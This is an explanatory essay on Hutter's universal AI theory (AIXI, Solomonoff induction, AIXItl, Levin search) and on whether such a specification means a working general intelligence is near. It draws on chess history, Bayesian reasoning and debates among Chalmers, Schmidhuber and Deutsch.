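# Does Having a Theory of General Intelligence Mean That a Working Machine Is Near?

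## Universal learning agents and the question they raise

A theory of general intelligence is a formal account of what an agent must do to succeed across a very wide class of tasks. The most developed one is universal artificial intelligence, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter first set out in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The theory centres on AIXI, an ideal agent that begins with no knowledge of its surroundings, learns from what it observes, and chooses its actions to collect as much reward as it can. The theory assumes only that a computer program could simulate those surroundings. AIXI is incomputable, meaning that no program can calculate its choices exactly, however long the program runs.

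There is an equation for an extremely capable agent, but nobody has built the agent. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) asked whether the mathematics meant that somebody had already solved artificial intelligence, and answered "Not quite", because the theory assumes infinite computing resources. Shane Legg wrote this as Hutter's doctoral student, two years before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind. It is hard to judge how far the theory is from a working machine without knowing what the theory contains. It starts from a measure of simplicity, builds a method of prediction on it, and then adds a rule for acting on the predictions.

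### Kolmogorov complexity

Take two strings of 24 bits:

```
010101010101010101010101
110100111000101101000110
```

A programmer can produce the upper string with an instruction that amounts to "print 01 twelve times". The lower string has no evident pattern, so the shortest instruction for it is probably "print" followed by all 24 digits. Kolmogorov complexity turns this difference into a number. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a fixed reference computer:

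```
K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }
```

Here U is the reference computer (formally a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program), p is a program, and ℓ(p) is the program's length. The formula gives the length of the shortest program whose output is x.

At 24 bits the saving is tiny and may vanish, since the words "twelve times" take up bits too, but it grows with the length of the string. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which a very short loop can print, whereas an irregular string of that length generally has no short program. Most strings are irregular. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter than n, so fewer than one string in a thousand allows a saving of more than ten bits.

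The value of K depends on the choice of reference computer. Any universal computer can imitate any other by using a translation program, so switching computers adds at most the length of that program to K, whatever the string. This addition hardly matters for a long string, but it can make up most of K for a short one.

K is incomputable, for a reason that also applies to the rest of the theory. Suppose someone looks for the shortest program for x by running every candidate. Some candidates stop and print x, some stop and print something else, and some are still running. No general method can determine which of the running ones will ever stop. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. As Legg explains, a very short program for x might exist but take an enormously long time to finish. The searcher can keep lowering the estimate of K but can't, in general, know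 when the estimate has reached the true value.

### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff addressed an old problem in prediction, that many explanations always fit the same data. Legg illustrates the problem with the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. If these are the odd numbers, 9 comes next. But the formula 2n−1+(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) also produces 1, 3, 5, 7, and then 33. Solomonoff's method keeps both explanations and gives more weight to the simpler one, as measured by program length.

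The weight of a program of length ℓ is 2^(−ℓ). That is the probability of writing the program by accident if a coin flip decides each bit, so every extra bit halves the weight. To see the method at work, suppose that only four programs exist, with lengths invented for the purpose:

| Program | Output | Length | Starting weight | Share after seeing 01 | Share after seeing 010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
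| A: print 0 forever | 000000… | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| B: repeat 01 | 010101… | 4 bits | 1/16 | 8/11 | 8/9 |
| C: repeat 011 | 011011… | 6 bits | 1/64 | 2/11 | 0 |
| D: repeat 0100 | 010001… | 7 bits | 1/128 | 1/11 | 1/9 |

The data so far are 0 and 1. Program A has the largest starting weight but would have printed 00, so it drops out. The other three have weights of 8/128, 2/128 and 1/128, which add up to 11/128. Dividing each weight by that total gives the shares in the fifth column. Programs B and D print 0 next, and program C prints 1. The predicted probability that the next bit is 0 is therefore 8/11 + 1/11, or about 82%.

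The next bit is a 0, which rules out program C. Programs B and D keep their weights, which are in a ratio of eight to one and rescale to 8/9 and 1/9. B outputs 1 next and D outputs 0, so the fourth bit has about an 89% probability of being 1. Solomonoff induction does the same update with every possible program.

The method also handles programs that describe a random process instead of one fixed sequence. An unlikely observation lowers the weight of such a program without removing it. Legg gives the example of a coin that is equally likely to have two heads, two tails or one of each, and that lands heads four times. This rules out the two-tailed coin. A fair coin had a 1 in 16 chance of landing this way, so the probability that the coin is fair falls to 1/17, and the probability that it has two heads rises to 16/17. The predicted chance of a fifth head is then 33/34.

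Solomonoff proved that if a computable process generates the data, his predictions converge on the true probabilities and their total error stays below a finite bound, even though the method starts with no knowledge of the process. But the method depends on what every program would print next, including programs that may run forever without printing anything, so, like K, it is incomputable.

### AIXI

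Prediction is enough for an astronomer, whose forecasts do not move the planets. A chess player has to act, and the actions change what happens next. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, combines Solomonoff's predictor with decision theory to cover this case. An agent and an environment take turns. In each cycle the agent sends an action, and the environment (whatever the agent acts on) returns an observation and a number, the reward. With letters that became usual in later work, the rule for AIXI's action in cycle k is:

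```
a_k = argmax[a_k] Σ[o_k r_k] … max[a_m] Σ[o_m r_m] (r_k + … + r_m) · ξ

ξ = Σ[q] 2^(−ℓ(q)), over every program q that turns
    the actions a_1 … a_m into the responses o_1 r_1 … o_m r_m
```

The square brackets show what each operation ranges over.

- a_k, o_k and r_k are the action, the observation and the reward in cycle k.
- m is the last cycle that counts, which sets how far ahead the agent looks.
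- q is a program that simulates an environment. It takes actions as input and prints observations and rewards. ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
- ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the combined weight of all the programs that reproduce the history up to now and then continue with one particular imagined future.
- Σ adds up over all possible observations and rewards, because the agent does not control those.
- max picks the best later action at each step, because the agent does control those. argmax returns the action itself instead of its value.

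A game from Legg and Hutter shows what AIXI does in one cycle. Someone tosses two coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. A correct guess earns a dollar. AIXI takes the record of all past guesses, tosses and payments, discards every program that would have produced a different record, and leaves the weights of the remaining programs unchanged. It then uses those programs to calculate the expected reward for each guess, including the reward in later rounds, and makes the guess with the highest total. It adds the outcome to the record and starts the next cycle. If the coins are fair, the programs that describe fair coins come to hold most of the weight, and AIXI guesses 1, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, the weight shifts to other programs and AIXI changes its guess.

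AIXI plans ahead because its formula alternates max and Σ. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where resting at the bottom earns a little reward in every cycle, climbing earns nothing, and sliding down earns much more. An agent will climb if it looks two cycles ahead, but not if it looks only one ahead. AIXI also needs no separate rule for exploration, because the sum already includes the later reward expected from resolving a useful uncertainty.

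### What the theory proves about AIXI

AIXI is often called "optimal" in descriptions of it, and the mathematics supports this as a claim about averages. No agent has a higher average expected reward than AIXI across all computable environments, with each environment weighted by the chosen prior (the starting weights 2^(−ℓ)). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) states outright that AIXI does not achieve the highest reward in every individual environment. Hutter and Legg, who are sympathetic to AIXI, co-wrote the paper.

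In some sets of environments, no agent could do well in all of them. Hutter describes a pair of environments in which the first action leads either to "heaven", where the agent gets full reward in every cycle, or to "hell", where it never gets any reward again. Action 0 leads to heaven in one environment, and action 1 does in the other. The agent has to choose before it has any evidence, so whatever it does, it fails completely in one of the two. Legg and Hutter make the same point with a game in which a questioner offers a player twenty ten-dollar notes, one at a time, and the player gets each note by saying "yes". After twelve rounds any sensible player says "yes" again, but the thirteenth "yes" gets the player shot, whereas a less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might have survived.

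The guarantee is also close to a restatement of the definition. AIXI is defined to maximise expected reward under the prior, so nothing can beat it by that standard. Hutter acknowledges this and compares it with standard problems in statistics where people accept a solution as optimal by construction. In the same work, he says he expects, but does not prove, that no program could learn significantly faster across all solvable problems. Some results do go beyond the definition, such as the proof that AIXI's behaviour converges to the best possible in classes of environments where any general agent can achieve this. But Legg notes that proofs of *rapid* convergence, like Solomonoff's for prediction, are impossible in some settings and were still missing in others when he wrote.

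AIXI is a specification, which defines the right output but gives no feasible way of finding it. Hutter says that his theory "formally" solves the problem of an unknown goal in an unknown environment, and explains in a footnote that a formal solution is a rigorous definition that picks out the answer uniquely. Such a definition can still be progress. With unlimited computing power, perfect chess is trivial because the rules define the problem completely. Hutter argues that driving a car would remain hard because nobody had properly defined the task. He saw artificial intelligence as having the same problem, and AIXI is his proposal for the missing definition.

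### The Legg-Hutter measure

If AIXI is the best agent by some standard, the same standard can score every other agent. Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

```
Υ(π) = Σ[μ in E] 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)
```

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence of the agent π. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, μ is one of them, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. AIXI has the highest score by construction.

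Some of the rankings are unexpected. Legg and Hutter find that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores lower than a crude learner that keeps a table of which action earned the most reward after each observation. Deep Blue plays only chess, a fairly complex environment with a small weight, while the crude learner picks up simple regularities in almost every environment. This ranking is defensible if "intelligence" should mean generality. Legg and Hutter admit that they do not know how well a human would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so the scale has a maximum but no known human level. Changing the reference computer can also reorder the agents, although Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be minor for very capable ones.

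AIXI and the measure are incomputable for the same reason K is. Each depends on facts about all programs, including programs that never stop. Legg and Hutter point out that even if K were known, calculating AIXI's expected future reward would be practically infeasible. With ten possible actions and ten possible responses in each cycle, there are already 10^40 different futures over twenty cycles. Incomputability also causes a conceptual problem, which Genewein and colleagues list among the theory's shortcomings. AIXI considers only computable environments but is not computable itself, so its hypotheses do not include a world that contains AIXI.

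Hutter's theory is one of several formal accounts. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it finds a proof that the change will increase its expected reward. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle describes living things as systems that persist by minimising an upper bound on how surprising their sensory input is, given their internal model of the world.

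### Intelligence explosions and the meaning of "near"

The timing of a working machine matters more if the machine could build better ones. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far surpassing every human in all intellectual activities could design still better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The philosopher David Chalmers laid the argument out in steps in *The Singularity* (2010). People first build a machine of human-level intelligence. They, or the machine, then extend the method that produced it to build one somewhat above the human level, which is better than people at designing machines. Repeating this step leads to a machine far above the human level. Chalmers added that the argument holds only if nothing prevents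 these steps, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Genewein and colleagues describe one possible form, hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. They note that friction in finite systems usually bends such a curve into an S-shape, and that nobody knows where this would happen for AI research, whose automation "has only just begun". An explosion could start late, and it could run slowly once it has started.

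The word "near" means little in this field without a number. Chalmers said that human-level machines would come "before long", by which he meant within centuries. Genewein and colleagues describe human-level artificial general intelligence as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. By human-level they mean about as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks. They regard current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to qualify. A sensible standard is to call a machine near if it will meet their description of human-level intelligence within ten years of the forecast. By that standard, a forecaster who read Hutter's paper in 2000 would have asked whether such a machine would exist by 2010, and one who reads it at the end of 2026 would ask about 2036.

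The equation did not change between those two dates. It defines the goal precisely, but no computer can run it. What, if anything, should a forecaster conclude from its existence?

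## The argument that a theory brings the machine near

A hopeful forecaster could answer that Hutter's equation settles the hard part and leaves only the work of making it run. In steps, the argument is:

1. A theory specifies the ideal general agent.
2. What remains between the theory and a machine is computation and engineering.
3. That remainder is small, or it is shrinking fast.
4. So a machine is near.

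The argument is valid as long as "small" and "near" refer to the same stretch of time. If "near" means within ten years, the remaining work must take no more than ten years. Someone can accept AIXI as the ideal agent and still think the remaining work will take a century.

### Chalmers and Schmidhuber on the missing algorithms

Several early forecasts of human-level AI extrapolated the growth of computing power. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distrusted them because he thought the main bottleneck was software and nobody was close to having the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but he put the probability of its arrival before 2100 at over one-half.

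Schmidhuber, who had proposed the self-rewriting Gödel machine, replied in 2012 that a "blueprint" for a universal AI already existed. His reasoning in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, an email interview from about the same time, starts from a search method that Hutter published in 2002. The method takes any precisely stated problem, such as splitting whole numbers into prime factors. It goes through mathematical proofs in order of length to find programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time limit, and it spends most of its time running the best program found so far. It factors any number almost as fast as the fastest program that provably can, apart from a delay that does not grow with the number.

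Schmidhuber concludes that the blueprint is nearly as fast as the best algorithm, even when nobody knows what that algorithm is, because almost all imaginable problems are so large that the delay hardly matters. He makes an exception for many real-world problems, which are so "small and simple" that the delay does matter. This exception undermines most of the claim. Problems come in infinitely many sizes, so a mathematician can fairly say that "almost all" of them are larger than any given limit. But the delay can be so long that every problem anyone has ever needed to solve is below the size at which the delay stops mattering.

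Schmidhuber was still hopeful. He wrote that work on scaling the theory down "may soon yield practically feasible yet still general problem solvers" for hardware roughly as powerful as a human brain. The interviewer also asked how likely it was that an AI of human level or below would make itself massively superhuman within hours or days. Schmidhuber answered "High for the next few decades", mostly because some of his own group's work seemed "almost there". In a survey chapter, Schmidhuber (2012) gave his best evidence that the gap between theory and a working machine was shrinking. Computing power per euro was growing by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade, and neural networks, which were fairly general but not universal, had begun to match people in pattern recognition contests.

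Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), was unconvinced. He said that he lacked the expertise to assess the proposal fully, but that past experience was a reason for caution about AI researchers' bold claims for their own frameworks. The large gap between the theory of Gödel machines and their implementation gave him pause. He asked for evidence that an implementation capable of starting an intelligence explosion was likely to be practically possible within, say, the next century.

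Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher whose comments appear at the end of Schmidhuber's chapter, saw no reason to believe that the work would help bridge the "enormous gaps" between machines and squirrels, nest-building birds or human toddlers. He was not interested in programs that read handwriting, but would have been impressed by a robot that built a model crane out of Meccano parts from a picture, or by a program that matched the mathematical or scientific work of outstanding school or university students.

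AI has since far surpassed the student standard in mathematics. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. Schmidhuber's "few decades" therefore looks more plausible than it did in 2012, and human-level AI may yet arrive before 2040, which would surprise Chalmers. But Chalmers had the stronger argument on the narrower question of whether anyone had the right algorithms. He meant algorithms that would produce human-level AI on hardware people could build. Schmidhuber's method would do so only once somebody found a way round the delay, so the right algorithm was still missing.

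### What Hutter's reduction leaves to do

The idea that only computation and engineering remain goes back to Hutter's first paper on AIXI, where he writes that he has reduced the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions". But just before that he writes, "We seem to have transferred the AI problem just to a different level." He adds that this shift has advantages but is in no way a solution.

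Both remarks are fair. Hutter had just described a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It tries every program up to a certain length and follows the one that can prove the highest expected reward for its choice. This takes far too long for anything except toy problems. Trying the promising programs first would help, but recognising them without running the others takes intelligence, which is what the designer is trying to build. Hutter mentions genetic algorithms and advanced theorem provers as possible aids, but he expects that removing the slowdown without giving up generality will "almost certainly" be very difficult.

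The reduction is still useful. Hutter points out that even the most general rival systems he knew of either relied on assumptions about the environment or were not clearly universal. But a forecaster can't tell whether a question is easy or hopeless just from knowing that it is computational.

Hutter also partly agrees with the many AI researchers who think that intelligence is a large collection of methods and knowledge with no simple formula behind it. He disagrees with them about theory, but says that in practice a designer should supply special-purpose algorithms from the start to reduce the computation needed. Many of these algorithms, he says, would probably simplify what the agent sees and does. AIXI does not contain them, so somebody has to invent them.

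Hutter takes seriously one further objection, that evolution carried out an enormous computation and may have stored some of the results in human genes as shortcuts that guide reasoning. A short general program might take far too long to find these shortcuts by itself. Engineers could copy them from the genes or the brain, but in that case, he admits, "the important part is still missing" from any simple definition of AI. The remaining work would include recovering the shortcuts, and faster computers alone might not be enough for that.

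The people who lead AI companies also disagree about how much is missing, as statements collected in *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026) show. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks that "maybe there's one or two big innovations needed". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that eyeballing the rate of improvement suggests human-level AI will arrive by 2026 or 2027. All three are judging existing systems rather than appealing to a theory of the ideal agent. Existing systems are a better guide to the remaining work than an equation that nobody can run.

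### A specification is not an algorithm: the case of chess

The argument from theory to machine is tempting partly because several different achievements can all pass for "solving" intelligence.

- A **specification**, such as AIXI, only states what counts as the right output.
- An **existence proof** is a physical example that shows a thing to be possible.
- A **feasible algorithm** finds good enough outputs with computing power that people can build.
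- A **working system** is a feasible algorithm that somebody has programmed, supplied with the data it needs, and got running.

Chess has all of these, and they arrived at very different times.

Perfect play in chess can be worked out from the rules by reasoning backward from checkmate. The procedure first labels every checkmate as lost for the player whose king is trapped. It then labels a position as won if the player to move has at least one move that leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if the player can move but every move leads to a position won for the opponent. It repeats this step until no new labels appear, and the remaining positions are draws. A programmer could write this procedure in a page, and it gives the right move in every position.

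In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated how much work the calculation would take. There are about 1,000 possibilities for a move by White and a reply by Black, and a typical game lasts about 40 moves by each side. That gives about 1,000^40, or 10^120, variations from the opening position. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10^94 years.

Shannon proposed a feasible alternative. The program looks only a few moves ahead, gives each resulting position a rough score, and reasons backwards from the scores as if they were final results. The score counts a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with adjustments for things like weak pawns and freedom of movement. These numbers summarize what chess players had learned and are not in the rules, and a program needs some knowledge of this kind. Hutter calls a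 player who relies on brute-force backward reasoning within a reasonable time "a very poor player".

Faster hardware helped, but slowly. By Shannon's count, a computer a thousand times faster can look one more move ahead for each side. Programmers also found a way to skip lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move, which in the best case doubles the search depth for the same amount of work. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. It examined up to about 200 million positions a second on specially designed chips, and its scoring formula used thousands of features of a position.

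Chess is still unsolved. Complete tables of perfect play exist only for positions with a few pieces left, and nobody knows whether White can force a win from the start.

| | Chess | General intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Backward reasoning from checkmate | AIXI |
| Existence proof | Strong human players | The human brain |
| Feasible algorithm | Limited search with a scoring formula, outlined in 1950 | Disputed |
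| Working system | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 | Not yet, if the standard is the median person at most cognitive tasks |

In 1950, a forecaster had the complete specification of chess, many strong human players as proof that strong play was possible, and the outline of an algorithm. The machine that beat the world champion was still 47 years away, so having the specification did not mean that the machine was near.

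The size of the calculation was an equally bad guide to when machines would play well. Checking all 10^120 variations in chess was as infeasible in 1997 as in 1950, yet Kasparov lost to a computer that year. In checkers, the program Chinook became world champion in 1994, thirteen years before its makers proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. So the fact that nobody can compute AIXI does not show that a capable machine is distant.

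General intelligence is harder than chess in at least one way. Chess programmers knew the rules and could write them into their programs, whereas AIXI, as Hutter notes, has to learn the rules of any game it plays. A feasible general algorithm must both learn and search efficiently, and Shannon's outline did not cover how to learn the rules.

The table also shows that the reassurance that general intelligence is possible comes from the brain. AIXI can't be an existence proof, since no physical computer can carry out its calculation. Chalmers's main argument that human-level AI will come within centuries relies on the brain and doesn't need a theory of the ideal agent. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the emulation will be an AI.

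### The theory as evidence

Someone could give up the claim that the theory makes a machine near and still think that it makes a near machine more likely. Bayes's rule gives the size of the effect:

```
                              P(theory exists | machine near)
odds after  =  odds before ×  ───────────────────────────────────
                              P(theory exists | machine not near)
```

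The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster in 2000 had not heard of Hutter's paper and gave a 20% probability to a machine within ten years. Out of 100 worlds that look the same to this forecaster, a machine is near in 20 and not near in 80. If a theory like Hutter's exists in 60% of the worlds where a machine is near and 30% of the others, it exists in 12 of the former and 24 of the latter. After hearing of the paper, the forecaster should therefore raise the probability to 12 out of 36, or 33%. The likelihood ratio is 60/30, or 2, so the odds double from 1:4 to 2:4.

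The top of the fraction can't be more than 1, so the ratio's maximum depends only on how likely the theory was to appear if no machine was near. A ratio of 2 is possible only if that probability was at most one half.

| Chance of the theory with no machine near | Highest possible ratio | A prior of 20% rises to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 22% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 24% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 10% | 10 | 71% |

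Hutter's theory probably had a high chance of appearing by 2000 even if general machines were centuries away. It combined Solomonoff's method of prediction, from the 1960s, with decision theory, whose modern form dates from the 1940s. Hutter didn't need a fast computer, a large body of data or a prototype. A ratio of 2 requires a forecaster to put that chance at 50% or less, which seems low for a combination of two well-known ideas. A ratio between 1 and 1.25 is easier to defend, and it raises the 20% by four points at most.

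For a forecaster at the end of 2026, any sensible prior already includes the theory, so counting it again would be a mistake. The forecaster also knows that ten years passed after the paper without a human-level machine, which nobody knew in 2000.

A comment below *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* suggests a way to give the theory more weight. The commenter measures progress in "fundamental innovations", each about as important as information theory, and guesses that one arrives every 25 years and that human-level AI needs three to seven more. Another reader proposes counting Hutter's work as one. If three are missing, the low end of the guess, and innovations arrive at random at that average rate, the chance that all three arrive within ten years is about 0.8%. If the theory is one of the three and somebody has just found it, two are missing and the chance is about 6%. If only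 one were missing, the chance would be 33%.

On these assumptions, finding the theory raises the probability by a large proportion, but 6% is still low, and a forecaster who already expected the theory to be found would have counted most of that rise. The assumptions are also generous. One reader objects to the constant rate because the number of people working on hard technical problems keeps growing. More importantly, the calculated rise applies only if a machine requires the theory. If engineers can build the machine some other way, finding the theory does not shorten the list.

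The confidence of researchers adds little to this. A commenter on the same interview recalls a survey at a conference on general AI in which forecasts peaked within the respondents' own careers and then fell away quickly. The commenter suspects that the respondents expected their own methods to succeed or fail by then, and left no room for methods that nobody had thought of. Another commenter doubts that this bias has much effect on Legg or Schmidhuber. But if researchers would say "almost there" whether or not it was true, a forecaster learns nothing from their saying so. A program that runs, and that keeps getting better at many different tasks as it gets more computing power, would be far stronger evidence that a general machine is near, because such a program would be much less likely to exist if general machines were still a long way off.

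### Deutsch's argument that the theory has to come first

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computation, argued in his 2012 essay "Creative Blocks" (abridged version at Oxford Martin School, 2012) that engineers need a theory to build the machine. If he is right, the lack of a theory is a reason to think that the machine is not near.

Deutsch has no doubt that artificial general intelligence is possible, because the laws of physics imply that a general-purpose computer can emulate any physical object, including the brain, given enough time and memory. Yet he held that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming a general intelligence than Alan Turing would have been. He thinks researchers failed because they did not know what they were trying to program. In his view, people are distinctive because they create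 new explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, which is how the philosopher Karl Popper explained knowledge. Without Popper's account, Deutsch says, nobody can even begin to guess what an artificial general intelligence would have to do in detail, so the philosophical progress has to come first.

Deutsch would not accept AIXI as the missing theory. For him, it specifies the wrong thing, so the argument from theory to machine fails at its first step. AIXI turns observations and rewards into actions, and he likens the idea of a machine that translates "experiences, rewards and punishments" into ideas to treating infections by balancing the bodily humours. In a passage of the full essay that the blog exde601e (2014) reproduces, he blames "inductivism", roughly the belief that knowledge comes from extrapolating observations. In another passage, which readers quote in a discussion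 of *Creative blocks*, he goes further and writes that the special ability of human brains "cannot be specified" in the way that all other attributes of computer programs can.

A defender of AIXI has a reasonable reply to part of this. Solomonoff induction starts with every possible program as a guess and throws out the ones that the data contradict. That is close to conjecture and criticism, and it is not the kind of extrapolation from data that Deutsch objects to. The reply is weaker on where the guesses come from. People invent a few good guesses, while Solomonoff's method begins with all of them, which is a large part of why nobody can run it. The defender has no answer to Deutsch's point about goals, because AIXI pursues whatever reward the environment sends and never chooses which problems are worth solving.

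The claim that a theory has to come first is much harder to defend. In reply to a critic who thought that designers would need complete knowledge of their own minds, Chalmers points out that brute-force emulation of a brain could produce human-level AI "without much theoretical understanding". People could experiment on the emulation and work out the theory afterwards. He adds that artificial evolution and machine learning might reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one. Natural evolution produced human intelligence without any theory, and engineers have often built technologies, such as the steam engine, before anyone could explain them.

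Deutsch's own estimate of the remaining work also supports this argument. Humans can create explanations and apes can't, he argues, so the information for this ability must be in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He concludes that "just a single idea" may stand between us and the breakthrough, though it will have to be one of the best ideas ever. But if the information is in the DNA, blind variation and selection put it there, and a computer search might find it again without anyone understanding it. The estimate is doubtful in any case. The two genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, and even if only a few of these matter, they are changes to an ape brain that already sees, moves, remembers and learns. The differences are therefore weak evidence of how much work it takes to build a mind from nothing.

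Deutsch's view is difficult to test against the progress of AI, because he does not count most of it. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI* summarises a later talk in which Deutsch held that progress in AI is not progress in artificial general intelligence, and that there was no sign that the latter was imminent. By "general intelligence" he means the ability to create explanations and choose one's own problems. A machine could match the median person at most cognitive tasks without having this ability, so a machine with general intelligence in the ordinary sense could be near even if Deutsch's kind was far off.

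In 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked David Deutsch about a future model, GPT-8, that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch accepted this as a test, saying it would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. Part of the test no longer looks remote. According to VentureBeat, the results that AI systems helped to produce in November 2026 included a candidate framework for quantising gravity, although people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. Deutsch cares most about the choice of problem. If a system trained without a Popperian theory of creativity passed the whole test, including choosing the problem itself, it would refute his claim that the philosophy has to come first.

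## The computing time that runnable versions need

Researchers who, unlike Deutsch, accept AIXI as the right specification still have to make it run. AIXI weighs infinitely many programs, some of which never stop, and considers every possible future up to its horizon. In the paper that introduced the theory, Hutter also described AIXItl, a version that limits each program to at most l bits in length and t computing steps per cycle.

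### AIXItl

The programs in AIXI's formula simulate environments, whereas those in AIXItl choose actions. Each one takes the history so far and outputs an action together with a rating, which is an estimate of the reward it will go on to collect. Simply following the highest rating would favour programs with inflated ratings, so Hutter admits only programs that come with a proof that they never overrate themselves. The exact expected reward is incomputable, but a program can still prove that it is at least a certain amount. The algorithm has nine steps:

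1. Write out every string of L bits and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard programs longer than l bits.
3. Alter the others so that they stop after t steps. A program that has not finished by then gets a rating of zero and an arbitrary action.
4. Start the first cycle.
5. Run every remaining program on the history so far.
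6. Select the program with the highest rating.
7. Carry out its action.
8. Receive an observation and a reward from the environment.
9. Start the next cycle at step 5.

Hutter proved that AIXItl's ratings are always at least as high as those of any program within the limits that has a proof of the required length. The costs, up to a constant factor, are:

```
set-up (once):   L · 2^L steps
each cycle:      t · 2^l steps
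```

Suppose l is 100 bits, or 12.5 bytes, about enough to store the text "Hello, world". There are about 1.3 × 10^30 strings of that length. If a computer performed 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest scientific supercomputers, and gave each candidate one step, a single cycle would take about 40,000 years. Hardly any program does something useful in one step, and with a billion steps each, the cycle would take 40 trillion years.

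Faster hardware barely helps, because every extra bit of program length doubles the work. A computer that is a thousand times faster can handle programs only about ten bits longer in the same time. Even if computers became a thousand times faster every decade, the upper end of the growth that Schmidhuber reported in 2012, getting from 100-bit programs to 1,000-bit (125-byte) ones would take 900 years.

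The set-up takes even more computing time. Hutter notes that L, the limit on proof length, is typically much larger than l, the limit on program length, because a proof about a program has to describe the program and then establish something about it. If L is 1,000 bits, the set-up takes about 10^304 steps, far more than the 10^120 variations that Shannon estimated for chess.

Hutter also lists weaknesses that faster hardware would not fix. A program might choose good actions quickly but take unreasonably long to justify them with a high rating, and AIXItl would ignore it. Some programs never overrate themselves, but no proof of this exists, or only a very long one. AIXItl may also follow a different program in each cycle, so one program may have to continue a plan that another began, which Hutter compares to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through.

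Hutter still called AIXItl "computationally intractable" in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who also works from theory towards machines, describes it as "physically infeasible" in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021).

### Guarantees "up to a constant"

AIXItl belongs to a family of methods that search through all programs. An early one is Levin search, which the mathematician Leonid Levin described in 1973. It suits problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding a factor of a large number. Levin search runs all programs side by side and gives each program of ℓ bits about 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time, the same weight that Solomonoff induction uses. Whenever a program prints a candidate answer, the search checks it. If some program of ℓ bits finds and checks the answer in T seconds, Levin search succeeds within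 about 2^ℓ × T seconds, even though nobody knew in advance which program would work.

The factor 2^ℓ depends on the program and not on the size of the problem. A computer scientist can therefore say that Levin search is as fast as the best program "up to a constant factor". If the best program takes one second, the constant has the following effect:

| Length of the best program | Levin search succeeds within about |
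|---|---|
| 10 bits | 17 minutes |
| 20 bits | 12 days |
| 30 bits | 34 years |
| 40 bits | 35,000 years |
| 100 bits | 4 × 10^22 years |

The guarantee is equally true in every row, but it is useful only in the first two or three.

Levin search can work in practice when a very short program is enough. Hutter credits Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, published in 2004, as the first practical implementation of this kind of search. It learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of discs between three pegs, for any number of discs. The solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, but a short program that calls itself can generate them all. The solver could also reuse programs from earlier tasks, which shortened the part it still had to find.

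Hutter's method of 2002, the basis of Schmidhuber's claim that a blueprint for universal AI already existed, replaces the multiplying factor with a delay, during which it looks for a proof that a fast program solves the problem. Leaving out some smaller terms, its running time on a problem of size n is at most:

```
5 · T(n) + c
```

T(n) is the proven time limit of the fastest program that has such a proof. The delay, c, is the same for every n but roughly doubles with each additional bit in the proof.

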